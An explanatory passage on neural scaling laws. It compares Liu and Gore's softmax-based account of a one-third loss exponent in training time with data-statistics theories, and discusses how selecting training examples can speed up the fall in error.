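In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore attribute the exponent to training steps instead of data. Their explanation centres on softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, the gradients passed back through softmax shrink as a power of training time, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In a single pass with constant settings, it is proportional to n, so the data exponent is also 1/3, whatever the text.

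For four Pythia models, fits with a free exponent gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* reports 0.30 for the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. Other fits agree less well with a fixed exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann runs separately for each network size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.

Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories apply to different stages of training. Early on, predictions are spread over many tokens and the statistics of the text matter, which gives exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. Later, the predictions become sharper and the exponent rises to 1/3. Alternatively, the theories may describe different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each sample many times and chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss, so their exponent mainly describes how loss falls with more text,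 while the one-third law describes how it falls with more training.

This difference bears on whether language models will run short of text. Liu and Gore argue that once a dataset is large and diverse enough, further passes over it can keep lowering the loss. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, the lowest loss depended on the amount of text even with strong weight decay, so at least at that scale, more training steps could not replace more data.

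### Choosing the examples

Every exponent so far depends on the assumption that the training examples are a random sample. Ben Sorscher and co-workers showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that selecting the examples can make the error fall faster than any power law, both in theory and in practice. For example, when a learner estimates a cut-off on an interval from random labelled numbers, the error falls as 1/n. If the learner can choose which numbers to have labelled, it can pick the midpoint of the remaining possible range each time. Each label then halves that range, so the error falls as 2^(−n). Twenty labels chosen this way locate the cut-off to within a millionth of the interval, whereas random sampling would take about a million labels.

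If the learner has to choose from existing examples, however, some of them must lie within a millionth of the cut-off, and a random collection needs about a million numbers to contain one. Selection reduces the number of examples to label and train on, but not the number to collect. In next-token prediction, the labels are already in the text, so selection mainly reduces training time.

The gain may also be small. In Hutter's lookup-table model, random sampling wastes examples on items already in the table. If every example is instead the most frequent item not yet stored, the exponent rises from a/(1 + a) to a. For Brill's clusters, where a is 1, this would double the exponent from 1/2 to 1. When a is 0.1, the exponent rises only from 0.091 to 0.1, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples instead of 2,048.
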